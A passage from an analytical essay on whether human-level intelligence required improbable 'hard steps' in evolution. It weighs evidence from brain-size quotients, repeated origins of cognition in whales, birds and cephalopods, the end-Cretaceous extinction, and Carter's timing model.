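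The quotient also doesn't measure what the brain contains. It misses the dense packing of neurons in birds, and nobody can count neurons in a fossil. This problem has led to an unresolved dispute about whales. Paul Manger argued that their brains grew large because they needed extra heat-producing cells as the oceans cooled, and that whales show no sign of complex cognition. Marino and colleagues replied that animals usually get bigger in colder climates, whereas toothed whales got smaller. They also described bottlenose dolphins that learned the grammar of an artificial language and copied both sounds and movements on request. The behavioural evidence is the stronger part of their reply, because it would show complex cognition whatever had made the brains grow.

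Mammals with larger brains relative to body size have done better at solving problems in experiments, but in MacLean's tests of self-control, absolute brain size predicted performance better than relative size did. The quotient is most useful for following one lineage through time or comparing close relatives, and much less useful for ranking distant species such as a dolphin and a parrot.

### Eight reported origins

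*Children of time* (Mussini 2023) uses fossils and evolutionary trees to date the rise of large brains in several groups of clever animals. The table gives its figures for vertebrates. The primate figures use a version of EQ that corrects for similarity between related species, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Lineage | Early quotient | When it rose | Later quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
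| Apes | About 1 | Within the last 17 to 18 million years | 3 to 4 in most species |
| Old World monkeys | About 1 | Within the last 17 to 18 million years | No separate figure |
| New World monkeys | About 1 | After 21 to 27 million years ago | 3 to 4 in capuchins and spider monkeys |
| Toothed whales | About 0.5 | About 35 million years ago, and again 15 to 20 million years ago | 4 to 5 in dolphins |
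| Elephants | About 0.2 | Between about 30 and 8 million years ago | Roughly 2 |
| Corvids | Unknown | Probably within the last 15 million years | Similar to apes |
| Parrots | Unknown | Probably by 30 to 40 million years ago | Similar to apes |

The dates for birds are the least secure. The oldest corvid fossils are mostly pieces of limb bone, which provide no evidence about the brain. For parrots, Mussini dates intelligence from the family tree rather than from fossils. Keas split from all other parrots 30 to 40 million years ago, and both lineages include clever species, so he infers that their common ancestor already had the abilities they share. The two lineages could also have evolved these abilities separately after the split.

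Mussini adds cephalopods, which have no EQ because the measure was designed for vertebrates, and counts at least eight origins of what he considers the preconditions of technological intelligence. These are high general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture, by which he means behaviour that animals learn from others in their group.

### Why they are all recent

Mussini finds that all eight origins fall within roughly the last 100 million years, and most within the last 40 million, even though animals have existed for well over 500 million years.

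He also looked for earlier candidates but found none convincing. Troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs that people have imagined evolving into something humanlike, had EQs similar to those of ostriches and chickens. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals from about 255 million years ago, had an EQ three times that of other mammal relatives of its time and had separately evolved something like a neocortex. But its EQ was 0.52, well below the average for living mammals.

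Mussini first models each lineage's intelligence as a random walk, as likely to fall as to rise at any moment. Intelligence can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so the highest level among animals rises over time even if nothing favours intelligence in general. This alone seems too slow to explain the exponential growth that Dale Russell found in a 1983 analysis, where his equation implies that the highest EQ among animals doubled about every 51 million years. Mussini therefore adds the growing number of species, which creates more chances for a lineage to reach any given level.

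A rough calculation shows that growing diversity can explain the timing by itself only if diversity grew fast. If eight lineages had each become clever at a random time in the last 540 million years, the chance that all eight did so in the last 100 million would be about one in 700,000. If the number of lineages had doubled every 100 million years, and clever ones had arisen in proportion, the chance would be about one in 200. With a doubling every 50 million years, it would be one in ten. Slower growth would be enough if brains were also spreading slowly towards the threshold, as Mussini proposes, or if the eight origins weren't independent.

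Biologists disagree about whether diversity grew like this. Some think the number of species levelled off long ago and that the apparent growth comes from gaps in older rocks. Mussini relies on simulations from 2022 that support exponential growth and accepts that the recent burst of intelligence would need a special explanation if diversity had levelled off.

Russell's curve has problems at both ends. For the earliest periods, he used living animals, such as lampreys and coelacanths, in place of extinct ones. At the recent end, three of his points are humans and their extinct relatives in the genus *Homo*. Observers on any planet would find large brains in their recent ancestry, so those points shouldn't count as evidence of a general trend.

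Intelligence also appears recent partly because researchers recognise it by signs such as tool use and culture, which are visible in living animals but hardly ever in fossils. If some lineage had learned to use sticks 150 million years ago and then died out, nobody would know. Endocasts reduce this problem for vertebrates, since an ancient animal with a dolphin's EQ should stand out, but they don't help with soft-bodied animals like octopuses.

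Still, Mussini offers a coherent alternative to a hard step. On his account, complex cognition took hundreds of millions of years to evolve because it depended on many small developments and many lineages, with no single improbable event. The repeated evolution of complex cognition fits this well, but we would also expect a cluster of origins if one event had made them all possible at once.

### How many of the eight count

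Eight groups is too many for the argument from selection effects. Apes should be excluded, leaving seven, because the growth of ape brains was part of our own ancestry. The two groups of monkeys inherited the same early primate brain as we did, so only the last stage of their brain growth was independent of ours.

Parrots and corvids also share part of the evolutionary history of their large brains. Ksepka and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 species of birds and dinosaurs, and found that the common ancestors of parrots and songbirds (the larger group to which crows belong) had already shifted to a steeper relationship between brain and body size. Parrots and corvids then each evolved relatively larger brains. In parrots this was mainly because their bodies shrank, while in corvids, as in human ancestors, bodies grew and brains grew proportionally more. Parrots and corvids therefore count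 as two independent origins for the last stage, but closer to one for the whole path from an early bird.

Whales, elephants, parrots and corvids are roughly four independent cases of a lineage enlarging the pallium it inherited, and the monkeys add weaker ones. Cephalopods are still the only independent case of complex cognition evolving all the way from a worm.

Choosing famous animals also distorts the count. In the analysis by Ksepka and colleagues, woodpeckers are in the top group for relative brain size with parrots and corvids, and bowerbirds probably are too, but neither is on Mussini's list. Either these birds are cleverer than most people realise, or a large brain relative to body size often comes without remarkable intelligence. The boundaries between lineages are also somewhat arbitrary. Mussini divides monkeys and apes into three lineages but counts all cephalopods as one, although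 he thinks octopuses and cuttlefish developed much of their intelligence separately. Other equally reasonable divisions would give six or twelve lineages.

*Paleontological Tests* recommends using groups of a standard kind, which makes it harder to choose only the successful ones. Placental mammals have about 20 living orders. Besides our own, two of these, the elephants and the order that includes whales, contain animals on Mussini's list. Birds have about 40 orders, and two contain animals on the list. The success rate is therefore about one in ten for placental mammals and one in twenty for birds.

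These rates are probably too high, because they leave out extinct groups. Many small-brained mammals that flourished after the dinosaurs, such as the pantodonts, have no living descendants. Relative brain size can also fall, as it did in moa, the giant extinct birds of New Zealand. The economist Robin Hanson's post *Brain Size Is Not A Filter* quotes a study of mammals that found wide differences between groups and concluded that growth in relative brain size "is not universal in mammals". Hanson still argues that human-sized brains were not hard to reach, because the biggest brains grew from one period to the next.

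Hanson is right that the biggest brains matter more here than average brain size. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so most lineages may do better without one, and their failure to evolve it isn't much evidence that it was difficult. Even if each order of birds had only a one-in-fifty chance of evolving a large brain, the chance that at least one of 40 orders did so would be 55%, provided they were independent. The small-brained lineages refute the idea that evolution pushes all animals towards intelligence, but they don't suggest that a hard step stood in the way.

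### Whether one extinction made room for them all

About 66 million years ago an asteroid hit the Earth, and all the dinosaurs except birds died out. An online post, *Was the K-T event a Great Filter?*, argues that this may have been the lucky event behind human intelligence. (K-T is an older name for the extinction, and a Great Filter is whatever makes advanced civilisations rare.) The highest encephalisation quotients (EQs), which measure brain size relative to body size, seem to have stagnated during the age of dinosaurs and risen only afterwards. If the impact cleared the way for both mammals and birds, elephants and crows benefited from the same lucky event as humans.

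In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues scanned 34 fossils, half from the first ten million years after the extinction and half from the Eocene, which followed. They compared these with older and younger mammals. Relative brain size fell after the extinction because bodies grew faster than brains. It rose only in the Eocene, separately in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and the hoofed animals from which whales evolved. Much of the growth was in the neocortex. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that survivors first grew larger as they took over the roles dinosaurs had left empty, and that larger brains became worthwhile once those roles had filled and competition increased.

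Birds did almost the opposite. Ksepka and colleagues found major shifts soon after the extinction, when several groups evolved smaller bodies and so had larger brains relative to their size. Mussini cites both studies when he argues that modern brain sizes appeared tens of millions of years too late for the extinction to have triggered them. His timing fits crows and parrots, but he understates how quickly birds in general changed.

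The delay is good evidence against a simple trigger, but it doesn't refute the claim that the extinction was necessary. Before the extinction, mammals ranged from about the size of a shrew to that of a badger. Elephants, whales and apes could evolve only with a wider range of body sizes, and the effects on brains could easily have taken ten million years or more to appear. Bertrand and colleagues also say that the effect of the extinction is hard to isolate. Rates of brain and body evolution sped up around the origin of placental mammals, and nobody is sure whether that came before or after the impact.

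Other events could have had a similar effect. Brain size first rose in whales and elephants around the time of a global cooling about 34 million years ago, and some researchers think cooler air made it easier for animals to have large brains, which produce a lot of heat. Mussini objects that parrots probably became clever in the tropics before the cooling, that primate and elephant brains grew in warm places, and that cephalopods aren't warm-blooded. The spread of flowering plants, which gave land animals much more food, may be a better candidate. Mussini treats this spread as part of growing diversity, but it is also a cause that crows, elephants and apes shared.

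It seems fairest, then, to treat the successes of land animals as correlated. How much this matters depends on how unlikely the shared event was, and a reply to the post points out that large impacts aren't very rare. If one comes every 500 million years on average, the chance of at least one in 540 million years is about two in three. If only one in ten of these would have been the right size and hit the right place to help, the chance falls to about 10%. Selection effects may skew estimates from Earth's own past, and without the impact some other lineage might have become clever later. But the extinction was extremely lucky only if almost no other impact, and no other kind of upheaval, would have had the same effect.

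### Whether cephalopods escape the objection

Octopuses would be good evidence against this objection if they had become clever without any help from the extinction. The early part of their history fits that condition. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) describes how a group of snail-like molluscs began to use their shells for buoyancy about 530 million years ago, and a centralised brain seems to have evolved at around the same time. About 275 million years ago, still long before the asteroid, the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid moved the shell inside their bodies, and those of octopuses lost it.

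Later increases in cephalopod intelligence are hard to date because such soft brains leave hardly any fossils. Mussini thinks the common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was much cleverer than an ordinary mollusc but not as clever as its modern descendants. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative of octopuses, has a fairly small, smooth brain, whereas several kinds of shallow-water octopus have folded ones. The folds therefore probably evolved more than once among octopuses, and fairly recently. Some of these changes may have happened after the extinction, which also killed the large marine reptiles and the ammonites, shelled relatives of octopuses. The objection may therefore apply to the most recent large increase in cephalopod intelligence, though it doesn't apply to the first.

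Octopus intelligence may depend on vertebrates in another way. An old idea is that cephalopods became clever because they competed with fish and other marine vertebrates and risked being eaten by them. If so, octopus intelligence might not have evolved on a planet without vertebrates. Octopuses would still show that an animal could become clever without inheriting a vertebrate's brain, but they would be weaker evidence of how often cleverness evolves where no vertebrate-like animals exist. Because we are vertebrates, the selection effect guarantees that our planet has vertebrates, and it would then also guarantee that octopuses had this reason to become clever. Amodio and colleagues call the role of competition with vertebrates speculative, and cephalopods also hunt one another, so this weakness in the evidence is possible but not established.

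### Short lives and large brains

Most theories of intelligence are based on studies of long-lived, social vertebrates. Apes and whales can live more than 40 years and corvids more than 15. They care for their young and form lasting relationships, so they have time to benefit from learning and companions to learn from. Most cephalopods live six months to two years, give their young no care after hatching, and form no lasting bonds.

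Amodio and colleagues think the loss of the shell explains this odd combination. Without a shell, a cephalopod was much more likely to be eaten, so selection favored reproducing early and dying young. It could also enter new places, where it had to find hidden prey and avoid many kinds of predator, and a better brain helped with both. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, support the part about life span, since they live for up to 20 years and breed repeatedly.

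Sea slugs complicate the idea that losing the shell led cephalopods to evolve large brains. Several groups of sea slugs also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they protected themselves with poison, stinging cells and camouflage, and their brains stayed small. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods responded differently because they already had a fairly complex brain when they lost the shell. This is plausible, but it was devised to explain a single case in which large brains evolved. If so, losing a shell isn't enough to produce a large brain, and much of the explanation lies in the earlier brain, which may have evolved to control arms and swimming.

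### The study of 79 species

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tests related ideas across many species. It uses a mathematical model in which larger brains need more energy but hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive and reproduce. The model allows two routes to a large brain. Animals that learn from one another benefit from living in groups. Animals that learn alone, by trial and error, can sustain a large brain only where learning brings in enough food to fuel it.

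Because cephalopods mostly learn alone, Basava and colleagues predicted that species in richer and more complex habitats would have larger brains, and that social life would have a weak, absent or negative association with brain size. They registered these predictions before the analysis. They went through 3,933 papers and collected data on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains, out of about 820 living species. Their statistical models accounted for body length, ancestry and how much research each species had received.

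The figures below are in standard deviations of brain volume, on a logarithmic scale. The range in the last column has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model.

| Comparison | Difference in brain size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor, compared with open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
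| Living in groups, compared with living alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Cephalopod species that live on the seafloor or in shallow water tend to have larger brains for their size, but species that live in groups do not. The result for groups was nearly the same among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone, so it isn't just due to octopuses, which are large-brained and mostly solitary.

The habitat result is stronger than the one for social life. The prediction about social life was easy to satisfy, because only a clear positive association with brain size would have contradicted it, and the data still allow a small one. When Basava and colleagues separated out 11 species that tolerate company without living in groups, those species had somewhat larger brains than solitary ones, though the range for the difference just included zero.

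The study also doesn't show why seafloor species have larger brains. Basava and colleagues used depth and living on the seafloor as rough substitutes for how much food each habitat offers, which they didn't measure. Shallow water also has more light, and therefore more predators that hunt by sight, so Amodio and colleagues could expect the same pattern. The data on predators had too many gaps to separate the two explanations. Basava and colleagues acknowledge that larger brains might also have allowed some species to move into difficult habitats. Differences among living cephalopods can't show why the whole group became so much brainier than other molluscs, a change that happened only once.

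### What different pressures add

Cephalopods evolved flexible learning despite short lives and little social contact. This is good evidence, at least for flexible learning, against the idea that complex cognition can evolve only in long-lived animals with rich social lives. If that idea were true, apes, whales, elephants and crows might all owe their intelligence to a way of life that is rare on other planets. Counting lineages couldn't reveal that shared luck, just as it couldn't reveal the influence of a shared gene or asteroid impact.

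The evidence for a single social cause is mixed even among vertebrates. Basava and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found a positive link between social life and cognition overall. But they also cite work in which fruit-eating predicted primate brain size better than group size did, and in which solitary mole-rats had more neurons than social ones. Mussini thinks the only pressure that all the clever lineages share may be a complex and changeable environment. Such environments are common and have existed for as long as animals have, so they can't explain why large brains appeared so late.

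Different selection pressures are weaker evidence of independent evolution than different genes or circuits, because animals facing different problems could still solve them with the same inherited parts. Different pressures may also have produced different kinds of intelligence. Social life could be unnecessary for learning to open a clam but important for the later evolution of ape-like reasoning. Octopuses aren't evidence against that possibility, because nobody has clearly shown that they reason like apes.

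## Only one lineage reached human level

Octopuses, crows and apes are evidence about how hard their own abilities were to evolve, but not about how hard it was to go further, because none of them builds up technology over generations. Even Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist famous for arguing that evolution repeats itself, thinks the gap between other animals and humans is large. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* reports a talk in which he argued that animals will never match people at introspection and abstraction, or understand jokes, irony or complex numbers. A hard step could therefore lie between a chimpanzee's abilities and ours, a possibility Shulman left open. How likely that is depends on what we can infer from only one lineage having reached human level.

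### Lineweaver's case against convergence

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver thinks we can infer a lot from the fact that only one lineage reached human level. In *Paleontological Tests*, he argues against the idea that there is an "intelligence niche" that other species would move into if humans left it, which he calls the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis after the 1968 film. He defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build and operate radio telescopes, because astronomers looking for aliens could detect that.

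He first criticises the argument from the fossil record of growing brains. Humans have the largest brains for their body size, so a chart of relative brain size that ends with humans will rise. A chart of nose length that ended with elephants would rise too, but nobody would conclude that evolution favours long noses in general. This is a good objection to treating our own ancestry as a trend.

Lineweaver also cites a 1995 debate in which Ernst Mayr pointed out that animals fall into more than 28 phyla and that intelligence had evolved in only one, the chordates, with the cephalopods a doubtful second. The astronomer Carl Sagan had argued that there might be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely but together offering a substantial chance of success. Mayr's count shows that most lineages never become intelligent, but this is compatible with Sagan's argument, which requires only one success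 per planet.

Dolphins are a more relevant case because they did evolve large brains. They have had them for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, so a large brain alone isn't enough for that. Lineweaver suggests that an animal living underwater without hands might be unable to build one, or might not want to. Dolphins are therefore a poor test of how hard the last stage was for an animal with hands.

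His definition also makes humans look more unusual than they may be. People built the first radio telescopes in the 1930s, so every earlier human society would have failed his test. The relevant difference here is between a chimpanzee and a person living 50,000 years ago, and his test can't detect it because both would fail.

### Isolated continents

In Mullen's (2008) interview *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes*, Lineweaver describes New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America, which drifted away from the other continents, as independent experiments in evolution. He says none of them produced anything more human-like than it started with. Our lineage took 2 to 3 million years to go from an ape's relative brain size to ours, and these places were isolated for 10 to 30 times as long. South America was separate from the lineages that led to humans for about 100 million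 years. As Gizmodo reports the argument, if evolution tended toward human-like intelligence, Madagascar should be full of advanced primates instead of lemurs, and New Zealand should have super-intelligent giant birds.

The 2 to 3 million years is an unfair comparison because it began with an animal that was already an ape, and none of these places started with apes. A better comparison is the 80 to 100 million years our own line took to evolve from the small-brained ancestor we share with elephants into modern humans. By that standard, the isolated lands had about enough time for this to happen once, and some had much less.

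Some other lineages also became more human-like. Monkeys from Africa reached South America while the continent was still an island, and the relative brain size of capuchins and spider monkeys rose to about that of most apes. New Zealand has the kea, a clever parrot. None of these animals came close to human level, but they are what we would expect if complex cognition evolves fairly often and the next stage takes longer or is harder.

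Lineweaver rejects the suggestion that other animals were on their way to human-level intelligence and humans simply got there first. He thinks zoologists would say that the cleverest animals on other continents are no closer to building a radio telescope than their ancestors were 50 million years ago. Several lineages have come much closer to humans since then, at least in relative brain size. But nobody knows exactly which abilities a species needs to build a telescope, so we can't tell whether those lineages were getting closer in the ways that matter.

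### What a run of failures can show

To see how much these failures could prove, suppose that each of eight lineages with complex cognition had an independent chance *q* of reaching human level by now. The probability that none did is (1 − *q*)^8. The table also gives the result for six isolated lands, because Lineweaver mentions "half a dozen" experiments.

| Chance *q* for each | None of eight lineages succeeds | None of six lands succeeds |
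|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 10^-6 | About 1 | About 1 |

If each lineage had a 50% chance of completing the last stage (*q* = 0.5), eight failures would be very surprising. But eight failures are only about 2.3 times as likely if *q* is one in a million as if it is one in ten. Excluding the apes, which belong to our own ancestry, leaves seven lineages on Mussini's list and slightly weakens the evidence. The failures therefore rule out a very easy last stage, but they barely help distinguish a moderately difficult one from one that needed extreme luck.

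The biologist Anna Dornhaus gets a much lower success rate by counting species instead of lineages. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, she notes that human-like intelligence evolved about once in 10 million tries if each species on Earth counts as a try, and once in one try if the whole planet does. She prefers the low estimate, though she points out that we wouldn't be discussing the question if we hadn't evolved.

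Both estimates could be true of the same planet, because a tiny chance for each species can add up to a good chance for the planet, as in the earlier example of a million species. We therefore can't tell from the low estimate whether Earth was lucky.

### Why the first species would be alone

The table rests on the assumption, which may be wrong, that we would be here to notice if another lineage had reached human level. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents others from doing so (pre-emption), most civilisations will find no equals on their planet even if such species evolve fairly easily.

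The first species to reach human-level intelligence could find itself alone without having driven any others extinct. According to Dornhaus, estimates of when human-like intelligence appeared usually fall between 250,000 and 50,000 years ago. If new lineages reached human level once every ten million years on average, the chance that another had done so in the last 250,000 years would be only about 2.5%. At that rate, the first species would almost certainly see no others yet, even on a planet that would eventually produce dozens.

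If observers nearly always belong to the first species to reach human level, the probability of 0.004 no longer applies, because they would find no rivals whether *q* was high or low. The failure of crows and dolphins to reach that level would then be almost no evidence that the last stage was hard, although the date when the first species did could still be evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom note that an intelligent species might not pre-empt others if it couldn't manipulate the world well enough to make technology. Most of the clever animals they discuss can use tools, though whales and dolphins may be exceptions. If a dolphin-like animal had become as good at reasoning as people are, it might have lived for millions of years without stopping apes from evolving. The absence of such an animal is therefore slightly more informative about how hard intelligence was to evolve than the absence of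 a second technological species.

### How far Neanderthals count as a second case

Neanderthals are the obvious test of pre-emption. They had brains about as large as ours, made complex stone tools and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. According to Mills and colleagues, researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If they did, only one species with human-like intelligence is alive today because of what happened after that intelligence evolved, so its rarity is weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve.

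But Neanderthals are a very weak example of a second lineage reaching human level independently. Their line split from ours about 500,000 to 800,000 years ago, while the human and chimpanzee lines split at least six million years ago. Neanderthals and modern humans were therefore a single lineage for roughly nine-tenths of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and much of the growth in brain size happened during that period. They also interbred, and most people whose ancestry is mainly from outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA.

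If Neanderthals had full language and cumulative culture, the simplest explanation is that they and modern humans inherited these abilities, or most of what the abilities required, from a common ancestor, so the two lineages would count as one success. If Neanderthals lacked something essential, it must have evolved in our lineage during the last few hundred thousand years, and they would count as one failure at that final stage. Neither case would show whether the earlier steps from an ape ancestor were lucky.

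*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, had a smaller brain than a chimpanzee but made tools as advanced as those of *Homo* species with brains three times the size of its own. This suggests that brain size alone didn't separate humans from other apes. But the species belonged to our own genus and may have inherited the relevant abilities before its brain shrank, so it may not be an independent case.

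The Neanderthal case makes it more plausible that one human-level species would displace another. It can't show that humans held back crows or octopuses, because neither was close enough to human level to be a rival. Humans could have pre-empted such distant lineages only if they reached that level first.

### Picking locks against the clock

Another way to look for hard steps is to use timing. The method comes from Brandon Carter's argument about the Sun's lifetime, and Robin Hanson explains it with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open in time.

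In the rare successful attempts, the two easiest locks take about their usual times. The other three each take 0.2 to 0.25 hours on average, and about as much time is left over at the end. The 100-hour lock therefore looks no harder than the 10-hour lock. Replacing the 100-hour lock with one that takes a million years on average would make success far rarer but would hardly change the times in successful attempts.

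A lock that takes far longer than an hour to open on average is about equally likely to open at any moment within the hour. Making it ten times as hard divides the chance at every moment by ten, so fewer people open it within the hour, but those who do take about as long as before.

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* gives the same result for planets. If a planet stays habitable for a time τ and intelligence needs *n* hard steps with average waiting times *a*₁ to *aₙ*, then:

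probability of finishing by time *t* ∝ *t*^*n* / (*a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*)

average time of step *r*, if all the steps succeed = τ × *r* / (*n* + 1)

The waiting times appear in the first formula but not the second. Observers can see only when the steps happened on their own planet, so they can't infer from the dates whether a hard step had one chance in ten or one in 10^1000.

The dates give some evidence about the number of hard steps. On average, the time left after the last step should be about the same as the time between steps, so the number of steps should be roughly the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Carter assumed that Earth had used about five-sixths of a 6-billion-year window. He thought four to eight hard steps were likely, with five or six fitting best. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21% of planets that produced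 intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

These estimates depend heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable. Mills and colleagues cite models that give complex life, or at least land plants, another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Dividing the 4.5 billion years elapsed by the time remaining gives about 4.5 hard steps for the shorter future and 2.4 for the longer one. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) also argues that a longer future implies fewer hard steps, but adds that even one hard step could make intelligent life extremely rare.

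### How many hard steps fit into human ancestry

Shulman and Bostrom use the timing model to conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. In successful cases, the dates of hard steps are scattered at random across the habitable period. The chance that two neighbouring steps fall within a time *g* of each other is 1 − (1 − *g*/τ)^*n*. The table shows this chance for the last two steps, using Carter's figures of six hard steps (*n*) and 6 billion years (τ).

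| Our split from | Million years ago | Chance that the last two hard steps both fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6 | 0.6% |
| Elephants | About 90 | 9% |
| Crows | About 320 | 28% |
| Octopuses | About 570 | 45% |

Two hard steps since the split from chimpanzees would be a remarkable coincidence, but one would not, because observers should appear fairly soon after the last hard step, whenever it happens. The model is therefore consistent with one hard step between an ape like a chimpanzee and a human, however improbable that step was. It is much less informative about earlier periods. The timing of two hard steps since the split from crows would not be unusual, so the case for or against them rests mainly on evidence from behaviour and brains.

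The model also leaves out some kinds of luck. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) extends it to include "try-once" steps, which a planet has only one chance to pass. Such a step adds no waiting time, so the dates give no evidence of it. Shulman and Bostrom give a biological version, in which the first nervous system to evolve takes over and prevents better designs from appearing. If most first designs were dead ends, Earth would have been lucky to avoid one, but its history would look ordinary.

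### How soon humans followed other clever animals

The last stage, from animals with large, capable brains to human level, came quite quickly, which is some evidence that it wasn't a hard step. Suppose that such animals have existed for 30 million years and that Earth will remain suitable for them for another billion. If the step is hard, then on planets where it happens, it is about equally likely to come at any point in that period, so the chance that it comes in any given million years is about 0.1%.

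Suppose instead that some lineage makes this step every 30 million years on average. The chance that the first success comes in the million years when it did is then about 1.2%. The observed date is therefore up to 13 times as likely if the step was this easy as if it was hard.

That ratio is generous because it assumes a waiting time of 30 million years, the one that fits the date best. If large animals had only another 200 million years, the ratio would be about 3 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom consider a billion years an upper limit, since a natural event could end the habitable period much sooner, especially for large mammals. It is also unclear when to start counting. A ratio between 3 and 10 seems reasonable, which is useful evidence but too weak to overcome a strong prior belief that the last stage was hard.

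Dornhaus, by contrast, takes the recent appearance of human-like intelligence as a sign that it was improbable, since it was missing for about 99.9987% of Earth's history. But any species that asks how probable its intelligence was soon after becoming able to will find that its intelligence is recent. The time since other clever animals evolved is more informative than the time since the Earth formed.

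### One-off events without bad luck

Carter's model assumes that only luck delayed the hard steps. Mills and colleagues dispute this and propose other reasons why an important change might seem to have happened only once, and late.

An evolutionary event may seem unique because evidence of other cases has been lost. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had separately done much the same. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plant. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably think such a merger had happened only once.

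This explanation works much better for ancient cells than for intelligence, because large brains leave large skulls and the relevant animals are recent. Mills and colleagues suggest that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no recognisable trace. But its large-brained ancestors and relatives would also have to have left no known fossils, so this is a poor explanation of why humans seem unique.

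Incumbency is a more promising explanation. Once a lineage has filled a role, it can outcompete newcomers before they become good at it. The first microbes to produce oxygen by photosynthesis may have prevented others from evolving the same ability in this way. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to evolve, which Mills and colleagues call "pulling up the ladder". Oxygen-producing life did this by removing the oxygen-free atmosphere in which life had begun. Humans may have similarly pre-empted their closest relatives, which would be an example of this more general process. Lineweaver himself allows that animals with heads might have prevented heads from evolving again, though he thinks this would be difficult to establish.

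Mills and colleagues attribute the late dates to changes in the environment. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere probably didn't stay above these levels until 420 to 400 million years ago. On these figures, humans could have evolved only in about the last 9% of Earth's history, whereas Carter counted all of it.

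This is a serious problem for counting hard steps. The roughly even spacing of the five popular candidates, 0.84 billion years apart on average, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some researchers used even spacing to choose candidates. But oxygen can't explain the last stage. Oxygen levels had been high enough for fire for some 400 million years before anyone built a radio telescope, and crows, apes and humans have all breathed much the same air.

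### Language

If there was a hard step after the apes, it should correspond to something humans have and other animals lack. Language is the most popular candidate. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the history of life contains two especially hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. Most animal signals concern the immediate situation, whereas people talk about things absent or imaginary. People also put phrases inside other phrases, so a fixed stock of words can express an unlimited number of ideas.

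Prokopenko and colleagues think both thresholds were hard because several things had to develop together. A code needs something that can interpret it, and the code must help maintain its interpreter. Genes, for example, are useless without the machinery that reads them, but they also carry the instructions for building it. For language, the equivalent would presumably be words, brains able to learn them and a community that keeps using them. They compare this to a saddle-shaped surface, on which a path is stable in one direction but a small push sideways sends it off course.

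The argument is a conjecture, and it seems more convincing for genes than for language. A partly working language can still be useful. Dornhaus cites honeybees, which dance to tell others where food is, and monkeys with different alarm calls for different predators. Arold adds that young songbirds learn songs from adults much as babies learn speech, using some of the same genes, including *FOXP2*. Some primates combine calls to change their meaning. These abilities could be gradual steps toward language, though no other animal is known to have combined them into anything like a human language.

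### Culture and memory for order

Cumulative culture is another candidate. Many animals learn from one another, and crows may pass on local ways of making tools. Arold lists possible teaching in meerkats and even ants. Humans seem special in that each generation adds to what it learned. Dornhaus attributes this partly to people's ability to understand and copy how someone else solved a problem, and partly to their unusual willingness to cooperate with non-relatives.

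A small improvement in learning could have had a very large effect. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a forum essay, suggests that the key event was culture's reproduction number, *R*, rising above one. *R*, a term from epidemiology, would here be the average number of people who learn a skill from each person who has it. If *R* is 0.9, a new skill reaches about 10 people on average before it dies out. If *R* is 0.99, it reaches about 100. If *R* is above one, the skill can keep spreading indefinitely.

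On this account, an ape just below the threshold could show almost no sign of cumulative culture. The large difference between people and chimpanzees would then be poor evidence that a lot of luck separated them. The explanation is attractive, but nobody has measured *R* in early humans, and a threshold can be hard to reach even if crossing it takes only a small change.

Some researchers instead emphasise memory for sequences. Language depends on word order, and making a complicated tool requires many actions in the right order, so a better memory for order could have helped with both. This ability has precursors too, since rhesus monkeys can remember the order of events and songbirds learn long songs. It is still unclear whether human memory for order is only better than other animals' or works in a different way.

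Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without precursors in other species. That makes it less likely that human intelligence depended on a single invention with no parallel, but it could still have required an unlikely combination of traits. If a species needed five traits and each appeared independently in one clever lineage in ten, only one such lineage in 100,000 would have all five. If having one trait made the others more likely to evolve, as may have happened with language and tool use, the combination could be much more common. Arold concludes that nobody can yet say which traits had to come first or how likely the whole set was.

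### Whether natural selection usually favours it

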